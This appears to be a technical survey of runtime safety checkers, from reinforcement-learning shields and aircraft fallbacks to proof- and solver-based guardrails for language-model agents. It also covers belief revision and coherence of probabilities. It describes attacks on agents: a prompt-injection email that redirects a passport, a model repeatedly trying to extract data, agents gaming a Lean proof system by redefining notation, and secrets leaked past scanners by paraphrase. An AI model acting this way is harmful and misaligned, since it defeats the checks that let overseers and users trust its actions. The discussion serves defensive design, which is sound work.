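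Suppose a shop's customers must eventually pay for every parcel it ships, either before or after shipment. A program that ships first and collects payment afterwards obeys this rule. If a halting monitor lets the shipment through, the payment may never come, and if it halts the program, it may stop a legal run. An edit automaton holds the shipment back until the payment arrives, then releases both actions in their original order. If the payment never arrives, the parcel never leaves. An edit automaton can therefore enforce a rule about what must eventually happen, which a halting monitor cannot do.

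Suppressing an action and inserting it later works only if the action can wait. The program may need the action's result before it can continue, as when it asks to read a file and then uses the contents. A car cannot postpone braking until more information arrives. The monitor also needs the means to perform any action it inserts. To insert refunds, for example, it needs access to the shop's bank account.

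### Training with the checker in place

A reinforcement learning agent improves by trial and error, and some of its errors could be dangerous. Alshiekh and his co-authors therefore put a checker, which they call a shield, between the agent and its environment during and after training. They compute the shield in advance from the safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, treating the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. They find the states from which the agent can avoid a violation whichever of these moves the environment makes. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the agent in those states and blocks all others.

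The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing the agent's choice only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a policy that has finished training, and the policy needs no information about the shield.

When the shield replaces an action, the trainer can penalise the rejected action or give it the reward the replacement earned. The second method gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with acceptable actions. Even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy will never propose an unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay in place after training under either method.

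The experiments tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and a water tank. Agents with shields performed at least as well as those without. They also learned faster in most of the tasks, but not in Seaquest, where the shield prevented violations and left performance unchanged. In the driving task, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training.

Later work gives reasons to be careful about the benefit to learning. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation on balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft, then tested them with the safety check on and off. In one two-dimensional docking set-up, agents that had trained with the check had come to depend on its interventions, succeeding in 92% of trials with it on and 34% with it off.

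Penalising each intervention during training made dependence on the check less likely. In the same task, success then fell only from 73% to 46% when the check was off, although success with the check on was lower than without the penalty. In the three-dimensional version, penalised agents did about equally well either way (89% and 92%). Results also varied with the random seed. Across all the experiments, the agents that performed best without a check had trained without one and received penalties for violations. That method can be used only where crashes during training are harmless.

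Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce published comparisons between safe and ordinary learning methods, and found that some studies had given the ordinary agents harder starting conditions or less careful tuning. After they corrected for this, almost all the improvement claimed for the safe methods disappeared.

Adding the checker only after training can hurt performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* found that agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one later, since a policy trained without one may rely on actions the shield forbids. A safety check and its penalty also reduced communication in *Learning When to Act* (2026), where controllers decide both what command to send and how long to wait before the next one. Switching off the check and penalty made the average interval between commands 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter across three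 tasks.

Engineers who intend to keep the checker have good reason to train the agent with it, but the agent's record with the checker is not evidence that it could manage without it.

### Accepting the safe and affordable part of a plan

Zhou and colleagues extend these responses from single actions to plans. In most of their battery experiments, the proposer submits four hourly actions at once. The checker simulates the plan up to the first unsafe transition, then looks for the longest prefix (opening stretch) that is safe and cheap enough. The controller executes that prefix without calling the slow, trusted solver. If no prefix passes, the solver computes one action, which the controller executes after the checker verifies it. Zhou and colleagues call this a repair, though the solver works from the current state and does not look for an action close to the rejected one.

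The cost test compares the prefix with what the solver would have spent. Let V(s) be the solver's total cost from state s to the end of the episode, and V̂(s) a fast estimate of it, usually from a neural network. A prefix that costs g and leads from s to s′ passes if:

g + V̂(s′) ≤ V̂(s) + τ|V̂(s)|

The number τ sets how much extra cost is tolerable. If the estimated remaining cost is 100 euros and τ is 0.04, a prefix that costs 30 euros passes only if the estimate afterwards is at most 74.

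The scheme decides safety by exact simulation and uses this estimate only for cost, because a check based on a learned score could accept an action just beyond a limit if the score were slightly wrong. A bad estimate can therefore waste money but cannot cause a violation.

The cost is also bounded. Adding the inequalities for successive prefixes cancels the values at the states between them. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, each accepted prefix adds at most τ|V(s)| + (2 + τ)ε to the solver's total cost. The error counts once per prefix, however many actions the prefix contains, because the test uses the estimate only at the prefix's two ends. Any excess from the solver's own steps is added to this bound. Zhou and his co-authors estimate ε from separate runs, so the cost bound is statistical and could fail in conditions unlike those runs, but the safety proof does not depend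 on ε.

The table shows results for the battery. Regret is the extra cost as a fraction of the cost when the solver acts at every step, so 0.5 means 50% more. The two very large values come mostly from violations.

| Proposer | Episodes with violations, acting alone | Regret, acting alone | Violations in the scheme | Regret in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B (language model) | 98% | 20.38 | 0 | 0.032 |
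| Gemma-4-E4B (language model) | 100% | 200.0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 0.349 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Reinforcement learner | 0% | 0.503 | 0 | 0.074 |

Used alone, the reinforcement learner broke no constraints, but its plans cost 50.3% more than the solver's. Inside the scheme, the excess fell to 7.4%. A separate experiment with plans from a simple forecast shows how much of this reduction comes from the cost test. With only the safety check, the scheme accepted every plan, and the cost was 44.5% higher than the solver's. With a learned cost estimate, the excess was 0.63%, and the scheme still avoided 60.4% of the solver calls.

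The time saved depends on how slow the solver is. Zhou and his co-authors also tested unit commitment (deciding which power stations to run), where the solver took about 98% or more of the computing time. With Qwen3-8B as the proposer, episodes ran 2.96 times as fast on average, with 2.1% regret and no violations. But a few episodes with very large gains raise that average, and total running time fell by a factor of 2.02. A simple rule that proposed leaving the stations as they were achieved a factor of 1.79, so most of the saving did not require a language model.

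An adversary can still raise the cost. When Zhou and his co-authors let an adversary maximise cost without restriction in a unit commitment problem, it exceeded the nominal cost allowance but broke no constraint.

All these zeros still depend on the solver always being able to find an action the checker will admit. In unit commitment, this could fail because a power station that has just shut down must stay off for a minimum time. Each shutdown in a series could be permissible, yet together they could leave too few stations available when demand rises. Checking single transitions does not prevent this unless the rule also requires enough reserve capacity, just as the car's invariant requires enough distance to stop.

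### What intervention costs

A fallback that runs most of the time is effectively the controller. In a version of the pendulum task in *Learning When to Act* with a fixed interval between commands, the safety check overrode the learner on 80.6% of steps. The combined system behaved much like a standard linear controller, so the learned component added little. The share of steps on which the fallback acts is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of violations, because a system can have no violations while barely using its proposer.

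Designers may rank avoiding interference above preventing accidents. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre. When that path, with a buffer, would meet the terrain, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and her co-authors report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

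To find the right moment for an activation, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not mind an activation within 1.5 seconds of the last moment when the manoeuvre could still succeed. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it depends on has failed. These exceptions make the system more acceptable to pilots but limit when it protects them.

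In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is strong evidence that a simple fallback, triggered late, can work in flight. But the proposer was a human, and a learned controller might trigger the fallback far more often or in situations its designers did not expect.

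An aircraft cannot escape danger by stopping. Hobbs and her co-authors describe fallbacks that end in a repeating path instead, such as a circle for a fixed-wing aircraft or an orbit that keeps a spacecraft at a safe distance without using its engines. The circle is safe only while the fuel lasts, so an indefinite guarantee needs an invariant that also requires enough fuel to land.

Fallbacks for different rules can conflict. For example, an aircraft about to hit the ground may also be about to leave its permitted airspace, and the manoeuvre that avoids the ground may take it across the boundary. One experimental design handles the most critical danger first, even if that breaks the other rule. An integrated system can search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, but such a system costs more and takes longer to develop.

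The standards body ASTM has a first standard, based on Simplex, for using the approach in unmanned aircraft. The theory is less developed for robots that handle objects. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, found weak formal support for long tasks that involve physical contact. A safe stopping state can be hard to define for these tasks, since an arm that freezes while pressing on a jammed part may keep pressing.

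## Rules, solvers and proofs for language-model agents

Checkers for cars and batteries receive numbers, whereas a language model writes text. A language-model agent receives a goal, then repeatedly writes a request to use a tool and reads the result, until it judges that it has finished. Its tools may send email, pay bills or delete files. A checker can't test a sentence such as "I'll take the nice hotel for the first night", so the agent must put its request in a form that a program can read.

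### From free text to a typed call

That form is usually a tool call, which names one tool from a fixed list and gives a value for each of its arguments:

book(hotel = "Aurora", night = 1, amount = 900)

An ordinary program reads this line and tests that the tool exists and that each value has the right type, such as a number for the amount. If the line fails, nothing runs. Everything else the model writes, including its reasons, has no effect outside the loop. As with the battery, the checker then has a state, an action and a model of what the action can lead to.

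The checker must test the call that actually runs. An agent might describe one payment and make another, or change a file after the check but before a tool reads it. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the formula it checks from the executable action, not from the agent's description of it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) freezes each call before the check by copying its arguments or noting which version of a file they refer to, and refuses any call for which it can do neither.

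A type does not constrain what a text argument contains. Li and colleagues give the example of a mail skill, a reusable third-party package of code and instructions for agents. Its code always sends an email, and its instructions tell the model how to write the message. Two versions of the skill have the same code and interface, but one uses a fixed template for the message and the other tells the model to copy a password into it. Li and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's evidence does not distinguish a safe version from a leaking one, no sound review can exempt either version from later checks.

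The system checks each call just before it runs, because the message doesn't exist until the agent makes the call. Its scan finds a registered secret only as written or in one of a fixed set of encodings, so it misses a secret that the model paraphrases, translates or splits into pieces. A rule about who may receive a message is therefore much easier to enforce than a rule about what the message may reveal.

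### Who does the reasoning

Suppose a family has 2,000 euros for three hotel nights, and its agent proposes to pay 900 euros for the first night and 500 for each of the others. The total is 1,900 euros, so a checker should allow all three payments.

A rule engine evaluates a fixed policy on each call. To keep three nights within a budget of 2,000 euros, the policy's author might cap each night at 600 euros. The cap is sound, since three nights then cost at most 1,800 euros, but it rejects the first payment. Ciliberto and colleagues use this example to show how a fixed rule can be too strict. The author could instead write the exact rule, that the money already committed plus the new amount must not exceed 2,000 euros, and a rule engine can evaluate that just as easily. But the author has to find this rule and show, before the agent runs, that every call it permits stays within the budget,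 including fees and late charges, and users have to trust the result.

The engine must be able to decide each rule immediately, but this still allows a wide range of policies. Ciliberto and colleagues describe FORGE, a 2026 system whose rules are written in the query language Datalog and can refer to the agent's past calls.

A solver takes a logical formula and searches for values that make it true. The solvers used here handle satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), meaning formulas that combine logic with arithmetic and similar subjects. The designers state axioms about what must remain true, software translates each proposed action into constraints, and the solver checks those constraints against the axioms when the call arrives. If an action's constraints contradict the axioms, the solver reports that no values satisfy both, and the action does not run. Wu and colleagues call their version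 executable proof-constrained actions.

When an action can have several outcomes, the solver should look for one that breaks the limit, and the checker should accept the action only if there is none. Checking that the action is consistent with the limit is not enough, because that requires only one outcome to stay within it. For example, with the charger that delivers between 90% and 110% of a request, a request to add 1 kilowatt-hour to a battery at 9 is consistent with the limit of 10, but the battery could reach 10.1. Wu and colleagues assume that each action has exactly one outcome, in which case the two checks give the same result.

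Users of this design have to trust the axioms, the translation of actions into formulas, and the solver, which is usually a large program. Some solvers can output a proof for a small checker to validate, so users no longer need to trust the solver. The solver must also be able to decide the rules in time. On harder formulas it may run indefinitely or give up, and a sound checker must treat either outcome as a rejection.

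Wu and colleagues treat the language model as an adversary that has complete knowledge of the axioms and can split a forbidden transfer into harmless-looking parts. In repeated trials of a multi-step money transfer, no attack succeeded and the checker blocked no legitimate action. In a simulated company system, a model tried for 12 rounds to extract data, then stopped and reported that it could not reach its goal. The designers created both scenarios, and the absence of successful attacks is expected when the attacks break axioms that the designers have written down, so these results are not evidence about harms that the axioms omit.

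The design does not need Gödel's incompleteness theorems or Turing's undecidability results, which the paper also presents as a possible foundation, on the idea that an unsafe action could trap even a very capable model in a paradox. The contradiction arises in the solver's formula, and the model fails because it has no other route to the tool. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that settles every case, but a particular model may still be safe. Wu and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from undecidability that an adversary can always drive a trained model into a forbidden state.

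With a proof checker, the agent must find a proof for each call and send it with the call, and the checker only has to verify it. Necula and Lee divided the work in the same way for packet filters. A rule can then be any precise statement, even one that no program could decide in every case. A proof checker can also accept every call that a verified rule engine accepts. If someone has proved that a policy permits only safe calls, applying that proof to a permitted call proves that the call is safe.

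| | Rule engine | Solver | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the hard work | The policy's author, in advance | The solver, at each call | The agent or its prover, at each call |
| What users must trust | The policy and the engine | The axioms, the translation into formulas and the solver | The contract, the tool models and the proof checker |
| Which rules it can enforce | Rules the engine can evaluate at once | Formulas the solver can settle in time | Any precise statement, if the agent finds a proof in time |

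All three also depend on accurate records and on the agent having no way around the check.

### The travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues build their system, Proof-Carrying Contracts, on a proof checker. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency runs the agent, and the family cannot inspect it. Both sides sign a contract with three clauses that must hold at every instant:

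money committed ≤ 2,000 euros

recipients of the passport ⊆ {consulate}

recorded rating ≥ 7 out of 10, for every booked hotel

The first clause counts commitments, including fees, so a charge that arrives late is already in the total. The third clause needs a judgement that no formula supplies, so the parties agree on a specific AI model and prompt to rate the hotel from photos and reviews. The contract treats the model's recorded rating as fact, although a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating.

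The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. The Airlock gives the agent five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. The agent can read the task's records and its messages but never the passport's contents.

The agent first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros. The Airlock writes the obligation itself, from the contract, its model of the booking tool and v, the agent's view of the current state:

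For every state s that satisfies the clauses and gives the agent the view v:

the model allows at least one outcome of the call from s, and

every outcome it allows satisfies the clauses.

The two conditions on outcomes are familiar. The first line adds the requirement that the proof cover every state the agent cannot rule out, because the agent cannot see the whole state.

The Belvedere's price fits the budget and the passport stays where it is. But one possible outcome is a booking at a hotel with no recorded rating, which breaks the third clause. The obligation is false, so it has no valid proof. Nothing runs, and the Airlock returns the reason. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the recorded answer.

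Next the agent gets a rating of 8 for the Aurora and asks to book it for 900 euros. The call can leave the records unchanged or add the booking. If it leaves them unchanged, the clauses still hold. If it adds the booking, they also hold because the family has committed only 900 euros, the passport has not been sent anywhere, and the rating of 8 meets the minimum of 7. The agent writes this argument as a short script in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that can fill in such routine steps automatically. The Airlock checks the proof and makes the booking, which leaves 1,100 euros for the other two nights.

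The agent then downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, with a request to send the passport to a different address. This is a prompt injection, text planted to redirect an agent. The agent tries to send the passport, but the Airlock rejects the call because the address does not belong to the consulate. The Airlock did not detect the fraud itself, just as it did not detect the commission. It would have accepted a booking at a commission-paying hotel with a rating of 7, at any price within the budget.

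The agent also claims its fee too early. The claim requires a proof that all three nights have confirmed bookings and that the consulate has granted the visa. Once both are true, the claim succeeds without the family's approval, so the family cannot withhold the fee.

If the agent could choose the statement to prove, it could prove something easier. A submitted file might also redefine a symbol so that the written obligation just means "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which agents exploited such changes to notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs. Their remedy is to build the statement directly in the internal language of Lean's kernel, where submitted notation has no effect.

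Every check in this example reduces to an addition, a comparison or a lookup, so a rule engine with the right rules would give the same verdicts. The example shows that the parties can state what must remain true without working out a permission rule for each tool, but it does not show a case where proofs are necessary. The larger advantage of proofs would come with clauses that no program can decide, and the travel contract has none.

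### Between one call and the next

The state can change while the agent writes its proof, as mail arrives, hotels cancel and the deadline gets closer. The Airlock therefore runs a control step repeatedly between calls. This step reads the state and then waits, corrects something or closes the contract. In the travel contract, it closes the contract and refunds the fee if the consulate refuses the visa or the 30-day deadline is near, and otherwise it waits. It has the same role as the fallback in the earlier designs. The designers prove once, before the contract starts, that if the clauses hold before the control step runs, they still hold afterward, so the step needs no new proof each time.

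The same routine also activates the contract. Nobody can be sure at signing what state the system will be in, so the control step activates the contract only when the state satisfies the clauses. Until then, the agent cannot make any calls.

The control step needs a margin because it runs at intervals. The cloud jobs from earlier cost 2 euros a minute, and their invariant keeps 6 of the 100 euros in reserve for a shutdown. If the control step runs once a minute and finds a bill of 93 euros, the invariant holds at that moment. By the next run the bill could be 95 euros, and a shutdown could then raise it to 101. The control step can therefore wait only if the bill is at most 92 euros.

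The agent's proof must also cover changes that happen while the agent writes it. Each request therefore specifies the view the agent used and an allowance of n control steps that may run before the call. The agent must prove the obligation for every state that up to n control steps could produce. The Airlock counts these steps and rejects the call if the allowance has run out. It also rejects any request based on a view from before the agent's last call, and each accepted proof authorises only one call.

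A longer allowance gives the agent more time to write its proof but makes the statement harder to prove. Suppose that under a different contract the agent pays the current room price and has 1,100 euros left. The price can rise by at most 2 euros per control step and stays fixed during the call. If the room is now at 1,085 euros, an allowance of 5 steps requires a proof that 1,095 euros fits the budget, which is true. An allowance of 10 steps requires a proof that 1,105 euros fits, which is false. An agent that needs 10 steps to write its proof therefore cannot book this room, even if the price never changes.

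### Why the clauses hold for any agent

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
- The tool models include every state that the real tools can lead to.
- The control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses, and preserves them afterwards.
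- The Airlock carries out its loop as specified.

The proof uses the same induction as the proof of the car's invariant, with an extra step for the delay before a call. The clauses held when the Airlock recorded the agent's view, and at most n control steps have run since, so the agent's proof covers the present state. The model includes the real outcome, and every outcome in the model satisfies the clauses, so the real outcome does too.

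Because a call's intermediate states also count as outcomes, the budget holds even while a payment is in progress. A rule engine that checks only the start of a call doesn't guarantee this unless its author has accounted for what the call might do while it runs.

None of the four assumptions is about the agent, but the agent could make one of them false. If it could post the passport's contents through its own network connection while a control step was running, an accurate model of that step would have to include that outcome, and nobody could then prove that the step preserves the clauses. Adding harmful actions the agent could take to the models of the other tools would not help, because the Airlock would have to reject every call.

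The Airlock therefore isolates the agent, for example in a container with no network access. The contract may allow one connection, to the company that runs the agent's model. Everything the agent reads then goes to that company, so the agent must not receive any secret that the company must not have. Because the agent is isolated, the parties can replace it without repeating the argument about the tools.

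The theorem does not guarantee that the family gets a trip. An agent that makes no calls breaks no clause, and the family gets the fee back when the control step closes the contract. A deadline can be enforced because it is a clause in the contract, and the control step starts closing the contract early enough to meet it. It is a further assumption that the records match the hotels' own books.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean 4 mechanisation with formal definitions and machine-checked proofs. The paper does not list which theorems the mechanisation covers; that is left to the code repository. The first assumption depends on Lean's kernel, which can have bugs. The Lean (2026) project page lists the reference kernel in C++ and independent kernels in Rust and Lean. If the Airlock required several kernels to accept each proof, a false statement would get through only if all of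 them wrongly accepted its proof.

There is no field test yet. The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs, and Ciliberto and colleagues report no figures on how often an agent finds a proof before its allowance runs out, or at what cost. There is some reason for optimism about the agent's share of the work. The developers of F*, another language for writing programs with proofs, report in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* that agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025. But a proof for a software project can take much longer than one that must be found before a hotel price changes.

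### What an axiom-free certificate establishes

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check the computations around a language model. When the model's output becomes structured data, such as a proposed file operation or a list of claims with the documents that support or contradict each one, software can attach a certificate, a Lean proof that a stated calculation or condition holds for that data.

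A certificate counts as valid only if Lean's kernel accepts it and an audit of its axioms finds nothing undeclared. The audit is necessary because Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and a generator could do so every time. Of the 46 audited declarations in Koomullil's code, 17 depend on no axioms. The other 29 depend on Lean's three standard axioms and on declared assumptions. Some of these assumptions are mathematical results that nobody has yet proved in Lean, some concern the security of cryptography, and some are judgements by AI models or people.

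"Axiom-free" means that the conclusion follows from the definitions by the rules of the logic alone. The inputs can still be false. For example, a certificate can establish that exactly 82.3% of an answer's claims are supported, given a model's judgement of which documents support which claims. If that judgement is wrong, the percentage has been calculated correctly from bad data. Koomullil draws the same distinction and does not try to certify that a diagnosis is right or that a legal brief is sound.

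One type of certificate blocks an answer when the retrieved documents contradict too many of its claims. On a public question-answering benchmark, it caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted, with a false-block rate of 6.4%. A simpler method based on text similarity had a false-block rate of 26.6% when set to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several versions of the protocol before this run. The proof covers the arithmetic and the blocking rule, but a fallible model decides whether a document contradicts a claim.

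The certificates for agent actions show the limits of an axiom-free proof even more clearly. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The certificate for a sequence of actions links these conditions into a chain, and its proof uses no axioms. In a file-system sandbox, the Lean-checked system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, compared with 28% for a deny-list of forbidden text patterns. The system missed the 95% target that Koomullil had registered in advance because the conditions were incomplete, and the log of the attacks that got through showed which clauses they lacked. The shortfall does not point to an error in Lean. The system blocked no legitimate destructive operation, so there was room to make the conditions stricter.

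### A certified design and the design in the experiments

PACE, the system by Li and colleagues, combines two rule-based checks. The first keeps a graph of where each value came from and searches it for a path to an unsafe effect from a secret or from text that an attacker may have written. It cuts any such path, usually by blocking the call. The second checks authority by breaking the call down into its effects and comparing them with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. These permissions limit such things as the purpose, the resource and the budget, and text from the model cannot add to them.

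The authority check and the data check can disagree. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of a web page, in a system that counts outgoing email as an unsafe effect. The authority check passes because the user has authorised the email. But the data check blocks the call because the summary is based on a page that an attacker may have written.

The certified configuration does not override a block. The final call must keep the path cut and pass the authority check, and Li and colleagues' proofs apply to this configuration. The second, looser configuration can restore a call that only the data check blocked. It can also send a repaired call without checking it again, although a repair may change what the call does. All the experiments used the looser configuration, as Li and colleagues state, so the measured rates do not describe the system with the full guarantee.

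Across eight benchmarks and three model families, the looser configuration had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 eligible comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Its task success was at most three percentage points below that of an agent without defences. The certified configuration cannot restore blocked calls, so it would probably complete fewer tasks, but how many fewer is unknown.

A study of 1,167 paired cases attributed most of the security gain to the authority check, which both configurations share. The looser configuration may therefore keep most of the protection against the attacks in these benchmarks. It gives up protection against attacks that stay within the user's authority, such as a web page that plants a false sentence in the summary for the colleague. Li and colleagues also ran a small search for attacks adapted to the defence, and it failed on all 30 targets. However,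 all 30 lay outside the user's authority, where the authority check applies most directly. Zero successes in 30 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%.

### What checking costs an agent

A simple check takes negligible computing time. The core calculation in the solver-based system of Wu and colleagues took 0.44 milliseconds on average, while an agent typically needs seconds to prepare a request. The 0.44 milliseconds excludes the time the model spends writing the action. Requiring proofs gives the agent more work, and a call never runs if the agent cannot find its proof.

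A checker can also help ensure that an agent stops. Afoud and Wu (2026) observe in *VReAct* that an agent in an ordinary loop cannot decline a task, so if it makes no progress, it keeps issuing requests until it reaches an outside limit. In their design, separate checks inspect the agent's steps and its final answer, and each check can reject only a fixed number of times. After that, the agent stops and reports which check failed. Every run therefore ends with an accepted answer or a stated refusal, whatever the model does.

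They tested part of this design with a model of 8 billion parameters on ten questions that each take four successive lookups. Without the checks, the agent answered none, and every run ended at a limit on steps or text. With the checks but no separate planning stage, it answered eight and declined two. Adding the planning stage made the results worse. Ordinary program code, such as a test that the answer appears in some retrieved text, made eight of the nine corrections and required no extra calls to a model.

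The evidence is thin because the study's 47 runs used only five distinct items. The versions with checks also handled repeated actions and long results differently, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement. Afoud and Wu present the figures as evidence about how runs end, not about accuracy in general, and they claim no formal guarantee.

Writing the rules and models may be the largest part of the work. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules so that this work can serve many contracts. A payment module, for example, would contain the payment tool, a model of its effects and a proof that the two agree under stated conditions. Contracts with different budgets could then share it. Combining two modules requires a further check, because a merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking call is running, and the payment module's model has to allow for that. The stated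 conditions also make later changes easier to handle. If a payment provider changes who can issue payments, only the contracts whose proofs relied on the old arrangement need review.

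## Checking beliefs and learned world models

The travel contract treats an AI model's rating of a hotel as fact, and Koomullil's certificates do the same with a model's judgement of what a document supports. A checker can't confirm the hotel's rating, but it can test whether a new belief contradicts the stored ones, whether a set of probabilities obeys the axioms of probability, whether a change in belief follows stated rules, and whether a learned model of the world reproduces what the system has observed. False beliefs can pass all of these tests. But a contradiction, which a checker can find without access to the world, proves that at least one of the beliefs involved is false.

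### Rules for changing a belief

Suppose the agent in charge of the home battery has stored three statements:

The meter works.

If the meter works, the battery is full.

The battery is full.

A technician then reports that the battery is not full. If the agent only adds the report, its stored beliefs contradict each other. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts whatever follows from those beliefs would accept any statement. The agent therefore also has to remove at least one belief.

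The dominant theory of such changes is the AGM model, which the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything the sentences imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates for revising the set when new information p arrives:

- Success: the new set contains p.
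- Consistency: the new set does not contradict itself, unless p does.
- Inclusion: the new set contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs together with p.
- Vacuity: if p does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent adds p and drops nothing.
- Closure: the new set contains everything it implies.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent pieces of information have the same effect.

If the agent learns that electricity is cheap tonight, the new belief conflicts with none of its stored beliefs. Inclusion and Vacuity then permit only one result, which is the old beliefs, the new one and whatever follows from them. The checker can reject a proposal that also drops the belief "the meter works".

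The postulates constrain the agent's response to the technician's report much less. The agent must accept the report and end up with consistent beliefs, but it may give up "the meter works", the conditional statement, or far more. Vacuity does not apply because the report conflicts with the old beliefs, and Inclusion rules nothing out because everything follows from the old beliefs and the report together. An agent that forgot everything except the report and its consequences would satisfy all six postulates.

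### Which belief to give up

A checker can be stricter if it has a ranking of the beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by "epistemic entrenchment", which measures how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first, so it normally keeps a law of nature and drops a single factual claim. If the battery's designers rank the conditional statement above "the meter works", the agent must conclude that the meter is faulty. A complete ranking determines the result of every removal, so the checker can compute that result and compare it with the proposal.

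One condition on the ranking is that a belief cannot rank above another that it implies, because giving up the implied belief forces the agent to give up the first one too. The designers have to decide whether a meter deserves more trust than a technician, since logic does not determine this. The proposer must not be able to edit the ranking, or it could protect its own guesses by ranking them higher.

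Programs have handled part of this work since the 1970s. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems (1979) stored each inferred belief with the reasons for it, so the program could withdraw the belief when its reasons failed. In the battery's memory, "the battery is full" depends on the other two statements, so only those two are candidates for removal.

Some AGM postulates are also doubtful as rules for an agent that reads untrusted text. In the travel example, a fraudulent email gave a new address for the passport, and the Success postulate would require the agent to believe it. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists among AGM's assumptions that the agent always accepts new information. It adds that the original postulates do not constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones, so a series of changes can be unstable even if each is acceptable. Other theories allow an agent to reject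 new information. A simpler remedy is to store "an email gives this address", which is true, and leave open whether the address is right.

Recovery, the most debated postulate, requires that if an agent removes a belief and later adds it back, all its original beliefs return. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Recovery would bring back both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel. A checker that enforced Recovery would reject the sensible response, which is to believe only that she had a child.

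### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

Many beliefs are matters of degree. Suppose a language model gives these probabilities for tomorrow:

P(sunny) = 0.7

P(cheap electricity) = 0.6

P(sunny and cheap electricity) = 0.2

Probabilities of 0.7 for one event, 0.6 for another and 0.2 for both are each plausible alone, but they can't all be right. They imply that at least one of the events happens with probability 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, and no probability can exceed 1. If the first two are kept, the probability of both must be at least 0.3. Probabilities are coherent if they satisfy the axioms: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of several incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

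The Dutch-book argument gives a reason to care about coherence. Suppose someone treats the three numbers as fair prices for bets that each pay 1 euro. A bookmaker sells them the bet on sun for 70 cents and the bet on cheap electricity for 60 cents, and buys from them the bet on both for 20 cents. They have paid a net 1.10 euros. If both events happen, they collect 2 euros and owe 1. If only one happens, they collect 1 euro, and if neither happens, they collect nothing, so they lose at least 10 cents in every case.

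A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a theorem that betting prices which break the probability axioms always allow a Dutch book. It also describes the converse theorem that, under some restrictions on the bets, prices which obey the axioms never allow one.

Philosophers disagree about whether this makes incoherence irrational, since the person can refuse to bet. Breaking the axioms can even be reasonable. Someone with no idea whether a difficult mathematical claim is true might give it a probability of 0.5, but if the claim is a logical truth, the axioms require 1. A checker with a proof of the claim would reject 0.5 as incoherent, even though it fairly reflected the proposer's information. For ordinary forecasts, the theorems matter mainly because they give an exact test that can run before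 anyone knows the outcome.

### Repairing the three numbers

The checker can replace incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, just as it replaced the car's acceleration with the nearest permissible one:

Choose a, b and c to minimise (a − 0.7)² + (b − 0.6)² + (c − 0.2)²

subject to a + b − c ≤ 1.

The original numbers exceed the limit by 0.1. The smallest change divides this excess equally, lowering a and b by 0.033 each and raising c by the same amount. The repaired probabilities are about 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233. They also satisfy the remaining conditions, including that c cannot exceed a or b.

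This repair reduces the total squared error whatever happens tomorrow, because moving the forecast to the nearest coherent point brings it closer to every possible outcome. If neither event happens, the total falls from 0.89 to 0.82. If both happen, it falls only from 0.890 to 0.887, and the forecasts for sun and for cheap electricity each get slightly worse.

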